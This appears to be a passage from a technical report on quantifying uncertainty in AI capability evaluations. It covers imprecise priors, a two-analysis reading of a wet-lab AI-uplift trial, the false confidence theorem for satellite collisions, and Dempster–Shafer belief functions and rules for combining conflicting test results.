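Walley also proposed sets of priors that come close to complete ignorance but still allow learning. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) describes one of his constructions, which mixes a single fixed prior with the set of all priors. For example, an evaluator could give 80% of the weight to a prior of 0.5 and let the other 20% go to any prior. The priors for D then run from 0.4 to 0.6, and the 40 failures shift this range to between 0.21 and 0.37. The evaluator still has to choose the fixed prior and its weight.

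Walley also proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model, which uses a set of prior distributions over the success rate. Before the test, the probability of D can be anything from 0 to 1. After 40 failures with perfect elicitation, it lies between 0 and 0.13 if the evaluator gives each prior the weight of one observed attempt, or between 0 and 0.39 if the evaluator gives each the weight of two.

This progress disappears when the evaluator includes the 0.3 chance of a faulty set-up. Some priors in the set put nearly all their probability on success rates close to 100%. Under those priors, 40 failures are almost certainly due to a faulty set-up, so the probability of D stays close to 1. Other priors keep it close to 0, so the range is again 0 to 1. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) examines the general problem that near-ignorance can, depending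 on the likelihood of the data, prevent researchers from learning about a quantity they observe only indirectly.

*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes how the apparent ways to escape inertia conflict with the reason people adopt sets of priors, which is to have beliefs that reflect only the evidence. For instance, an evaluator who restricts the priors to between 0.1 and 0.9 needs a reason to exclude 0.95. The philosopher Bradley argues that sets of priors are still worthwhile. He compares theories by whether they are coherent, allow learning, and are unaffected by irrelevant differences in how a problem is presented, and concludes that some imprecise models do better overall than ordinary probability.

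In the running example, a regulator can correctly conclude from a range of 0.04 to 0.78 that the answer depends heavily on the prior. But the regulator must also know that the evaluator chose the prior's limits of 0.1 and 0.9, since different limits would give a different range.

### One wet-lab trial, two analyses

The wet-lab trial with 153 participants produced both a null finding and a probability that AI helps, because the researchers analysed the data in two ways. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques.

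The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

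#### The planned analysis

The main outcome, which the researchers chose before the trial, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio, the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

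This result provides no evidence that the AI models helped people complete the workflow, but the interval ranges from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. The p-value of 0.759 is the probability of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference, not the probability that AI is useless.

The trial was too small for such a difficult workflow. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later calculated that, with so few successes in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

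#### The later Bayesian analysis

Because so few people finished the workflow, the researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability that the effect is positive at 85.5%.

This analysis supports a statement about the probability of a benefit, but only under the model's assumptions. The model treats the tasks as related, so a result on one task affects the estimates for the others. The analysis was also post hoc, designed after the researchers had seen the results. The figure of 1.42 is for a typical single task, not the whole workflow.

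The model estimated a 77.8% probability that AI help is beneficial for the three core tasks together. Using only the nine people who completed all three, with a uniform prior for each group's success rate, would give about 37%. The model's figure is higher because the model also uses results from the separate tasks, where the AI group often did better. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

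A regulator would probably care more about whether AI helps enough to be dangerous than about whether it helps at all. Suppose the regulator's limit is a doubling of the success rate on a typical task. If the uncertainty about the ratio is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures, the probability of an effect that large is about 13%.

Neither analysis covers newer models. In a study reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND examined the trial's AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. Under the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials for the DNA task. They found that only 29 had used the right DNA fragments with the right method in their final attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate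 at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original coding implies.

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the low success rate to bad advice from the models, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Their findings are a reason not to use 1.42 as the estimate for current models, but they did not run a new trial, so they cannot say how much more those models would help.

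### How worse data can make a risk look smaller

A more basic objection is that a probability can be falsely reassuring when the data are poor. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) illustrates this with satellite collisions.

Satellite operators use noisy tracking data to estimate how close two satellites will pass and to calculate the probability that they will collide. If the estimated paths miss each other and the tracking is precise, this probability is low. As the tracking gets worse, the probability first rises but then falls towards zero, as if very poor tracking made the satellites safer.

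The probability falls because a collision can happen only within a small area, whose size depends on the satellites and not on the data. As the data get worse, the operator's uncertainty spreads over a much larger area, and less of the probability falls inside the small one. If R is the combined radius of the satellites and S is the uncertainty in each direction, measured as a standard deviation, the highest collision probability that an operator can calculate is:

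1 − e^(−R²/(2S²))

When S is ten times R, this maximum is 0.5%, so the operator will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues say that uncertainties larger than this are normal.

Setting a very low alarm level helps less as S grows relative to R. A NASA team treated collision probabilities above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this level would identify 91% of head-on collisions when S is 10 times R, 65% when it is 20 times R, and none when it is more than about 34 times R.

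#### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond satellites. Their theorem applies to methods that turn data into a continuous probability distribution over an unknown quantity, as most Bayesian methods do when the quantity is continuous. For any confidence level below 100%, such as 99%, and any frequency below 100%, such as 99 times in 100, some false claim about the quantity will receive at least that much confidence at least that often.

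The proof uses a range around the true value so narrow that the distribution almost never puts more than 1% of its probability inside. The claim that the value lies outside this range is false, but it almost always receives a probability of at least 99%. The proof works for any amount of data, although more data may require a narrower range.

The false claim in the theorem's proof depends on the true value and may be one that nobody cares about, so the theorem does not show that every probability is misleading. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check whether the affected claims matter in each application, as the claim that the satellites will not collide clearly does.

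They trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to one. When poor data make the probability of a collision low, the rule makes the probability of no collision high, even though the data do not support that either. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, argues for degrees of belief that can be low for both a claim and its opposite. He agrees that analysts should use genuine prior information when they have it, so he is mainly criticizing the use of default priors when they have none.

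Balch and colleagues propose a different standard: a method may assign 95% or more confidence to a false claim no more than 5% of the time. They prove that ordinary confidence intervals meet this standard if the analyst claims only that the true value lies inside the interval.

#### A reply from confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the usual satellite calculation is misleading, but they blame something narrower: combining a vague prior for one quantity with a question about a nonlinear function of it. In the satellite case, the prior is flat over positions, while the question is about distance. There are many more positions far from a satellite than close to it, so the flat prior strongly favours a large distance.

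Their alternative is a confidence distribution, which combines the confidence bounds at every level into one curve. It looks like a Bayesian distribution, but statisticians build it so that its 95% bounds are correct 95% of the time. In the satellite problem, they build it directly for the distance, without first assigning probabilities to positions.

Cunen and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation where the satellites were just close enough to collide. They generated 100,000 sets of measurements at each noise level. As the noise increased, the Bayesian method gave a higher and higher probability of no collision. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in "no collision" only 5% of the time. In one of their examples, the Bayesian probability of a collision was just under 0.05, while the confidence distribution gave 0.22.

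This does not contradict the theorem, because Cunen and colleagues claim protection only for statements that a quantity lies within a single interval, and the false claim in the proof is that the value lies outside a narrow range. They add that experienced satellite analysts already know about the problem and use a high collision probability as a warning, without treating a low one as a guarantee of safety.

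#### When the problem affects capability evaluations

D is much less vulnerable than a collision because it concerns a single success rate and a one-sided threshold. With a prior of 0.5 and the 0.7 chance of elicitation, the probability of D is 0.28 after 40 failures, 0.42 after 10 and 0.5 after none. With less data, the probability moves back towards the prior rather than towards zero. If elicitation is perfect, D has a confidence of 0.13 after 40 failures by the one-sided bound and a probability of 0.12 under a uniform prior, so the two approaches hardly differ.

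The problem is worse when harm requires several steps. Suppose the model must be able to do all five steps of a task to be dangerous, and an evaluator with no evidence gives each step an independent probability of 0.5. The probability that the model is dangerous is then 0.5^5, or 1/32, so the evaluator is about 97% confident that the model is safe without having run any tests. Dividing the same task into ten steps, each again given a probability of 0.5, would reduce the probability of danger to 1/1,024.

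Worse evidence can then make a dangerous model look safer, as it does with satellites. For a model that can do all five steps, good tests might raise the probability of each step to 0.95, which makes the probability of danger 0.77, while weak tests might raise each step only to 0.6, which makes it 0.08.

The evaluator can avoid this within probability theory by setting a prior for the danger as a whole, or by dropping the assumption that the steps are independent. That assumption is doubtful, because the same general skills may help a model with several steps. If the model can do either all five steps or none, the probability of danger is 0.5. If the evaluator assumes nothing about how the steps are related, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

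## How belief functions separate lack of support from disbelief

A belief function lets an evaluator who has no evidence about the five steps of a harmful task assign zero belief both to the claim that the model can do a given step and to the claim that it cannot. The claim that the model can do all five steps then also has zero belief, as does the claim that it cannot. Both would still have zero belief if the task were divided into ten steps.

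Belief functions began in statistics, where Arthur Dempster showed in 1967 how probabilities for one question can set upper and lower limits on the probabilities for a related question. Glenn Shafer named belief functions and developed Dempster's idea into a general theory in his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. Researchers often call this theory Dempster–Shafer theory.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

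The evaluator divides a total of 1 among the possible conclusions, and each share is called a mass. Evidence for the capability justifies a mass on D, and evidence for its absence justifies a mass on not D. The rest, called the uncommitted mass or ignorance, goes to "either" and supports neither claim.

Two values for D follow from the masses:

Bel(D) = mass on D

Pl(D) = 1 − Bel(not D) = mass on D + uncommitted mass

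The belief in D, Bel(D), is the total support for D. The disbelief in D, Bel(not D), is the total support for its opposite. The plausibility of D, Pl(D), is 1 − Bel(not D). Belief and disbelief can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the uncommitted mass. If there is none, Bel(D) and Pl(D) are equal and behave like an ordinary probability.

The definitions also cover more than two possibilities. *Reasoning with random sets* (Cuzzolin, 2024) defines the belief in a group of possibilities as the total mass on sets that lie entirely inside the group, and the group's plausibility as the total mass on sets that overlap it.

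Belief functions are useful for tests that have a ceiling. Suppose a model gets full marks on a saturated cyber test, and the evaluator puts a mass of 0.8 on "High or Critical" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The belief that the model is at least High is 0.8. The belief that it is Critical is zero, but the plausibility is 1. With probabilities, the evaluator would have to divide the 0.8 between High and Critical, although the test does not distinguish between them.

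### The mass for the 40 failures

To build the masses for the running example, the evaluator can first assume perfect elicitation. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would then have a 0.87 chance of at least one success in 40. The evaluator puts 0.87 on not D, because 40 failures rule out the capability if the test would have revealed it. The remaining 0.13 is the chance that a model with the capability would fail every attempt. The evaluator leaves this mass uncommitted, because in that case the failures are not evidence either way. D gets no mass, because the failures don't support it.

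The next step, discounting, moves mass from a conclusion to the uncommitted share because the source may be unreliable. Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* gives the example of a witness, Betty, who tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Similar witnesses have been reliable 90% of the time, so he has a 0.9 degree of belief that a tree fell. The other 0.1 does not support the claim that no tree fell, because an unreliable witness can still happen to be right.

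In the running example, the set-up is the source, and the testers estimate a 0.7 chance that it would bring out the capability. The evaluator multiplies the 0.87 mass on not D by 0.7, which reduces it to 0.61. The uncommitted mass rises from 0.13 to 0.39, and the mass on D stays at zero. So Bel(D) = 0 and Pl(D) = 0.39.

The 0.61 is the overall chance that the test would have detected a model with a 5% success rate. It depends on the test's quality, not on how common such models are.

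The evaluator must apply the discount once, to all 40 failures together, because the 0.7 applies to the set-up as a whole. Discounting each failure separately and then combining the results would wrongly leave only 0.24 uncommitted.

The table shows how the values change with the number of failures, next to the probability of D from Bayes' rule.

| Failed attempts | Bel(not D) | Pl(D) | Probability of D with a prior of 0.5 |
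|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

With fewer attempts, the plausibility of D rises towards 1. A poor test therefore cannot produce strong disbelief in the capability, whereas poor tracking data can produce a high probability that two satellites will miss each other. But this is true only if the discount is accurate. If the testers had wrongly estimated a 0.95 chance of elicitation, the same 40 failures would have given a disbelief of 0.83.

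### Untested models and disputed models

An evaluator could assign a 50% probability of having a dangerous capability both to a model that nobody has tested and to one with strong evidence on each side. A belief function assigns very different masses in the two cases.

| Model | Mass on D | Mass on not D | Uncommitted mass | Bel(D) | Pl(D) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Running example, after 40 failures | 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
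| Untested | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong evidence on both sides | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

All of the mass is uncommitted for the untested model, but only 0.10 of it is for the disputed model, so a regulator can tell the two apart. The disputed model's masses could come from combining two independent results by Dempster's rule, the most common way of combining belief functions. One result would support D to a degree of 0.82, and the other would support not D to the same degree.

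An evaluator who reports only Bel(D) leaves out much of this information. Bel(D) is zero both for the untested model and for the one that failed 40 times, and a reader could mistake either zero for a finding that the capability is absent. The evaluator needs to report at least two of the three masses so that readers can work out the third.

### The link with Bayes' rule

The plausibility of 0.39 equals the likelihood ratio for the 40 failures when elicitation is in doubt, because both are the probability that a model with a 5% success rate would fail every attempt in this test.

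Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, explains that when an evaluator combines a belief function with an ordinary prior, the plausibilities serve as likelihoods. Evidence that supports a claim to degree p, and does not support its opposite, is 1/(1 − p) times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Here the support for not D is 0.61, so the failures are 1/0.39, or about 2.6, times as probable if the model lacks the capability as if it has it.

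To combine the masses with a prior of 0.5, the evaluator multiplies each part of the prior by each mass that is compatible with it:

- D gets 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.195, because only the uncommitted mass is compatible with D.
- Not D gets 0.5 × (0.61 + 0.39) = 0.5, because both masses are compatible with it.
- The remaining 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.305 pairs D with evidence for not D. This is a contradiction, so the evaluator drops it.

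The first two figures add up to 0.695. Dividing 0.195 by 0.695 gives a probability of 0.28 for D, the same result as Bayes' rule. Priors of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.04 and 0.78, also as before.

The evaluator can report a belief function without choosing a prior, which is an advantage over reporting a probability but not over a likelihood ratio, which doesn't need a prior either. Two regulators who disagree about the prior can each combine their own with the same masses. But the belief function uses the same 40 failures and the same estimate of 0.7, so it contains no new evidence, and if that estimate is wrong, the masses are wrong too.

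The exact match also depends on the simplified meaning of not D. Suppose the alternative to D is a model that succeeds in 2.5% of attempts. With perfect elicitation, the likelihood ratio is 0.35, so the evaluator puts 0.65 on the alternative. Multiplying this by the discount factor of 0.7 reduces it to 0.45 and gives D a plausibility of 0.55. But a direct calculation that includes the doubt about elicitation gives a likelihood ratio of 0.70, which doesn't match that plausibility.

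The two figures differ because either kind of model might have succeeded at least once with a working set-up, so the 40 failures are also evidence that the set-up was faulty. A fixed discount ignores this evidence. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by calculating the likelihood ratio first and building the masses from it. The alternative then receives a mass of only 0.30.

Pearl identifies a broader limitation behind this. A single belief function usually cannot represent the knowledge of an evaluator who knows how probable a result is with and without the capability but has no prior probability that the model has the capability. The running example is an exception because a model that never succeeds is certain to fail the test.

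### Belief and plausibility in catastrophe forecasts

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends using belief and plausibility for expert forecasts of AI catastrophe. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability of an AI-caused apocalypse. The brief covers forecasts, not evaluations of particular models, so it does not show how well the method works on test results.

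Lohn introduces the method with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and does not know what is on the other three. The observer's belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars. If the observer assumes that the unseen sides resemble the ones already seen, the probability is 1/3. The difference between belief and plausibility comes from not knowing what is on the unseen sides, and imagining rolls of the die cannot reduce it.

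He writes such a judgement as a triplet of numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die, the triplet is 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. In the running example, the triplet for D would be 0, 0.61 and 0.39.

Analysts can also discount an expert's triplet. In Lohn's example, an expert assigns 0.2 to catastrophe, 0.8 to no catastrophe, and nothing to ignorance. An analyst who considers the expert only 30% reliable would change these values to 0.06 for catastrophe, 0.24 against it, and 0.70 for ignorance. The belief in catastrophe falls from 0.2 to 0.06, but its plausibility rises from 0.2 to 0.76 because the belief against catastrophe also falls.

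The brief applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.001, while a concerned group gave it 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could still have the same belief in extinction, 0.0005. The sceptics would then have a certainty of 0.4995 that it will not happen, and the concerned group only 0.0015, so they would disagree only about the evidence against extinction. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants for these separate figures.

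He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence for a risk is and how strong the evidence against it is. An evaluator could answer the same questions about D.

In a footnote to the brief, Lohn calculates a probability from a triplet by dividing the certainty for an event by the sum of the certainties for and against it. This gives 1/3 for the die. For the running example, it gives 0/0.61, or zero, and it would still give zero after a single failed attempt. The formula is unsuitable when all the evidence points one way, so it would mislead an evaluator after a null result.

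Lohn accepts that the approach has serious limits. Analysts can choose among several rules for combining experts' judgements, and the rules can give different and sometimes paradoxical answers. Experts may find it as hard to judge the strength of evidence about a catastrophe as to judge its probability, and because they have more practice with probabilities, their belief values might be less accurate. But people may find it easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true. Lohn mainly argues that belief and plausibility communicate risk more clearly, not that they predict it better.

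Evaluators can justify their numbers better than these forecasters can. In the running example, the 0.87 follows from the number of attempts and the threshold, and testers can check the 0.7 on reference models. There is no comparable way to check how much evidence an expert has about extinction.

### Three readings of a belief value

Researchers have never agreed on what a belief value means. Cuzzolin writes that the interpretation still needs clarifying, and reports that Dempster and Shafer themselves complained of continuing confusion about it. The choice of interpretation affects what a regulator can conclude from a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.39.

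#### A lower bound on a probability

On this reading, belief is the lowest probability that the evidence allows and plausibility is the highest. This works for the die because between one and four of its sides have stars, so the chance of rolling a star must be between 1/6 and 4/6.

After the 40 failures, the probability of D can reasonably be higher than its plausibility of 0.39. An evaluator with a prior of 0.9 correctly reaches 0.78, and any prior above 0.62 leads to a probability above 0.39. A regulator who takes a plausibility of 0.39 to mean "at most 39% likely" could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

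*The Dynamic of Belief in the Transferable Belief Model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices* (2013), which Philippe Smets co-wrote, attributes most criticisms of the theory to treating belief as a lower probability. Shafer says he chose the name "belief function" to prevent this reading.

#### A measure of evidence

Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin's *Two Views of Belief* (1992) distinguishes belief as a generalized probability from belief as a representation of evidence. On the second view, the disbelief of 0.61 measures how strongly the test alone, without background knowledge, supports the absence of the capability. It is compatible with a probability of 0.78 for D, because that probability also depends on a prior that strongly favours D.

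This reading suits evaluation reports best, because testers can describe what their test contributed and leave the overall judgement to the regulator. They must then state clearly that 0.61 is not the probability that the model is safe.

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to a related assumption in Dempster's approach, that new information leaves the underlying probabilities unchanged. In the running example, the underlying probability is the 0.61 chance, assessed before testing, that the test would expose a model with the capability. An evaluator who starts with a 0.9 probability that the model has the capability expects a success if the test is good enough. When all 40 attempts fail, this evaluator should conclude that the test probably was not good enough and lower the 0.61 to 0.14. With a prior of 0.5, the figure falls to 0.44.

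Levi's point is correct for anyone who has a prior, and combining the masses with that prior makes this correction. An evaluator without a prior cannot calculate the correction, so the 0.61 can only describe the test.

#### The transferable belief model

In *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, Smets (2013) separates belief functions from probability altogether. In his model, a mass is an amount of belief that supports a set of possibilities without supporting any smaller part of it. When new information rules out some of the possibilities, the mass moves to those that remain.

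He illustrates this with an army camp that has three posts, only one of them occupied. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random to stand guard. The first soldier always goes to post 1 or post 2, the second may go to any post, and the third always goes to post 1. An attacker who knows only this has a belief of 1/3 that post 1 is occupied, because the third soldier has a 1/3 chance of being picked. The first soldier's 1/3 chance supports "post 1 or post 2" as a pair.

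The attacker then sees that post 2 is empty. The first soldier's share moves to post 1, so the belief that post 1 is occupied rises to 2/3. The plausibility that post 1 is occupied remains 1.

On the lower-bound reading, the probability that post 1 is occupied ranges from 1/2 to 1, not from 2/3 to 1. The attacker would consider every probability distribution that fits the soldiers' habits and update each one. In one of these distributions, the first soldier always chooses post 2 and the second always chooses post 3. Seeing post 2 empty would then rule out the first soldier and leave the other two equally likely, so the probability that post 1 is occupied would be only 1/2.

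Smets concludes that analysts who treat belief as a bound must justify using Dempster's method of updating, which gives the narrower range. He argues in his own defence that the attacker has no probabilities for which post each soldier would choose, so there is nothing to update. This makes the model consistent but removes the most obvious way to check a belief value. Testers can compare a 0.7 chance of elicitation with results on reference models, but it is unclear what observation would show that a belief value was wrong.

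### Provable or true

Pearl's main objection is that Bel(D) is the probability that the evidence proves D, when we want the probability that D is true. In the running example, 0.61 is the probability that the test was good enough for the model's failures to prove that it lacks the capability. Bel(D) is zero because no number of failures could prove that the model has the capability.

He compares this with finding a fault in an electronic circuit. An engineer usually wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely it is that nothing else could explain the problem. An engineer who replaced only components with a high belief value might leave a probable fault in place. Similarly, a regulator who required safeguards only when Bel(D) was high would require none for models that nobody had tested.

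Pearl uses an example about a sandwich to show that belief can also behave strangely. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will toss a fair coin to guess which. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has a 50% chance of winning whatever the filling, so he doesn't need to know what it is. But his belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If Mary told him the filling, his belief would rise to 0.5, whichever it was. Someone who relied on belief alone to make decisions might therefore pay for that useless information.

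#### Replies to the objection

Shafer replies that people use belief functions because they sometimes cannot construct a convincing probability that a claim is true, not because they prefer to know whether it is provable. For example, evidence about a witness's reliability does not by itself give the probability that a tree fell. Likewise, an evaluator who knows how good the test was but has no basis for a prior cannot get the probability of D from that knowledge alone.

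He also dislikes the word "provability", because it suggests a repeatable event. Witnesses like Betty may be reliable 90% of the time, but listening to them will not prove 90% of the time that a tree fell on his car, since most of them talk about other things. Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, answers that the proof always depends on the particular testimony, and that its probability follows from Betty's reliability. The two disagree here mainly about wording, because both arrive at 0.9 in the same way.

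The sandwich story is a more serious problem, and the replies to it are weaker. Under Pearl's principle, a claim that deserves some degree of belief whichever way a question turns out deserves at least the lower of the two degrees now. Shafer agrees with Smets and Nic Wilson, another participant in the debate, that this is not a general rule of good reasoning. Wilson points out that sets of probability distributions violate it too. Belief functions are therefore not alone in having the problem, but that does not make belief a good guide for Paul.

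Smets argues that objections based on probability do not apply to his model because it has no connection with probability. Pearl calls this defence convenient but dangerous, because a connection with probability helps analysts notice when a result conflicts with common sense.

#### Whether the gap measures ignorance

Pearl also denies that the gap between belief and plausibility reliably shows how much is unknown. In his example, one of three prisoners will be executed, each with probability 1/3. One prisoner persuades the guard to name another who will go free. If the prisoner who asked is the one to be executed, the guard can name either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. Once the guard has given a name, the asker's probability of execution could be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on how the guard chooses. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of exactly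 1/2, which leaves no gap even though nobody has learned how the guard chooses.

Shafer answers that the rule does not apply here because it requires information to be selected without bias, and the guard never names the prisoner who asked. Pearl considers this distinction too hard to use in practice and asks for a precise test of when the rule is safe. Both points matter for evaluations. If a developer publishes only the tests that its model failed, those tests could leave little mass uncommitted, and a narrow gap between belief and plausibility would partly reflect how the developer chose the results.

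#### What a likelihood ratio leaves out

Pearl proposes a smaller role for belief functions than guiding decisions. People often find it natural to say that evidence supports a claim to some degree, so an analyst could record their judgements as masses, convert these to likelihoods, and then apply Bayes' rule. He asks whether the conversion would lose anything that people need, and he complains in his rejoinder that the other participants did not answer.

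The untested model has a plausibility of 1 for both D and not D, while the disputed one has 0.55 for both. Each pair gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so a prior of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for both models. Converting the plausibilities to a probability therefore loses the difference between having no evidence and having strong but conflicting evidence, even though that difference affects which test a regulator should ask for next.

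An evaluator who prefers probabilities can keep the same information by listing each result's likelihood ratio separately. The report on the disputed model would then list ratios of 5.5 and 1/5.5, and the report on the untested model would list none.

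## Combining tests that conflict or share evidence

The masses for the 40 failures leave out the knowledge test, on which the model beat the experts. To include that score, the evaluator assigns it separate masses and combines the two sets.

The evaluator puts a mass of only 0.3 on D and leaves 0.7 uncommitted, because the knowledge test is a proxy. The 0.3 is a judgement, but it is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so testers could check it on reference models.

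### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one result by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the conclusion compatible with both. Uncommitted mass is compatible with every conclusion, so its product with a mass on D goes to D.

| | Knowledge test: 0.3 on D | Knowledge test: 0.7 uncommitted |
|---|---|---|
| 40 failures: 0.61 on not D | Conflict: 0.18 | Not D: 0.43 |
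| 40 failures: 0.39 uncommitted | D: 0.12 | Uncommitted: 0.27 |

D and not D can't both be true, so the 0.18 in the first cell is the conflict between the two results. Dempster's rule drops it and divides the other products by 1 − 0.18, or 0.82, so that they add up to 1. This step, called normalising, gives 0.14 on D, 0.52 on not D and 0.33 uncommitted (the figures add up to 1 before rounding). The knowledge test raises Bel(D) from 0 to 0.14 and Pl(D) from 0.39 to 0.48.

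Bayes' rule is consistent with this result. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios, 0.39 and 1.43, gives 0.56, which is also the combined plausibility of D divided by that of not D. With a prior of 0.5, the probability of D is 0.36, up from 0.28 without the knowledge test.

Both calculations multiply because they treat the two results as independent. *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning* derives a general form of Dempster's rule from independence assumptions of this kind. In the running example, the rule assumes that whether the set-up worked is independent of whether the knowledge score reliably indicates the capability.

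The answer can change a lot if the independence assumption is wrong. Suppose that the knowledge score is a reliable sign only in cases where the failures prove nothing. The two results then never contradict each other, and the masses are 0.30 on D, 0.61 on not D and 0.09 uncommitted. If the score is instead a reliable sign only in cases where the failures would prove absence, the masses are 0 on D, 0.44 on not D and 0.56 uncommitted. Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule, which covers the special case of independent sources, so that an analyst can state such a relationship explicitly.

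### Yager's rule and the cause of the conflict

Yager's rule starts from the same products but moves the conflict to the uncommitted share, as *Toward a combination rule to deal with partial conflict and specificity* (2008) describes. This leaves 0.12 on D, 0.43 on not D and 0.46 uncommitted, and gives a Pl(D) of 0.57.

The two rules make different assumptions about why sources conflict. An evaluator who uses Dempster's rule trusts each source to the degree its masses indicate. The contradictory combination cannot have occurred, so the evaluator rules it out and raises the probabilities of all the others in the same proportion. An evaluator who uses Yager's rule takes the contradiction as a sign that at least one source is misleading. Since the evaluator does not know which one, that part of the evidence supports neither conclusion.

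Someone who trusts the sources even less could use the disjunctive rule, which assumes only that at least one of them is reliable. According to Cuzzolin, this rule multiplies the two sources' belief values. The failures give D a belief of 0 and the knowledge test gives not D a belief of 0, so both products are 0. All the mass is then uncommitted, as it would be if nobody had tested the model.

Dempster's assumption is more reasonable for the running example. A model can know a subject well and fail at practical work in it without anything having gone wrong. The masses already allow for a faulty set-up and for a knowledge test that proves little, so Yager's rule adds doubt without a clear reason. Its result also no longer agrees with Bayes' rule. The plausibilities of D and not D become 0.57 and 0.88, which would turn a prior of 0.5 into 0.39 instead of 0.36.

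### Zadeh's counterexample

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised Dempster's rule with an example about two doctors, which is described in *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package. One doctor gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01, while the other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule gives a brain tumour a probability of 1, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

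The same thing can happen with capability levels. Suppose a model's cyber capability must be Low, High or Critical. One evaluator puts 0.99 on Low and 0.01 on High, while another puts 0.99 on Critical and 0.01 on High. High is the only level they both give any mass, and the product of those masses is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what remains to sum to 1, so High gets a mass of 0.0001 / 0.0001, or 1.

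Bayes' rule gives the same answer if each evaluator's figures are treated as likelihoods. The first evaluator's results then have a probability of 0.99 if the model is Low, 0.01 if it is High and 0 if it is Critical. For the second evaluator's results, the probabilities are 0, 0.01 and 0.99. Multiplying the two sets gives 0 for Low, 0.0001 for High and 0 for Critical, so any prior that gives High a nonzero probability leads to a posterior probability of 1 for High.

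The certainty therefore comes from the inputs, not from anything peculiar to belief functions. The first evaluator rules out Critical by giving it a zero, and the second rules out Low in the same way, so High is the only level left if both are right.

#### Discounting the evaluators

A common defence of Dempster's rule is that analysts should discount sources before combining them, because few deserve complete trust. If an analyst considers each evaluator 99% reliable, 0.01 of each evaluator's mass becomes uncommitted. Dempster's rule then gives Low and Critical 0.49 each and High 0.015, and leaves 0.005 uncommitted. An analyst using Bayes' rule can make a similar repair by replacing the zero likelihoods with small positive ones. If each evaluator's likelihoods are 0.98 for the favoured level and 0.01 for each other level, equal priors give High a probability of 0.005.

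A 1% doubt is thus enough to turn certainty that the model is High into near-certainty that it is not. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) points out this sensitivity and argues that a deeper problem is that the theory requires analysts to judge a source's reliability as if they did not know what it had reported. They therefore cannot use the disagreement as evidence that the evaluators are less reliable than they seemed.

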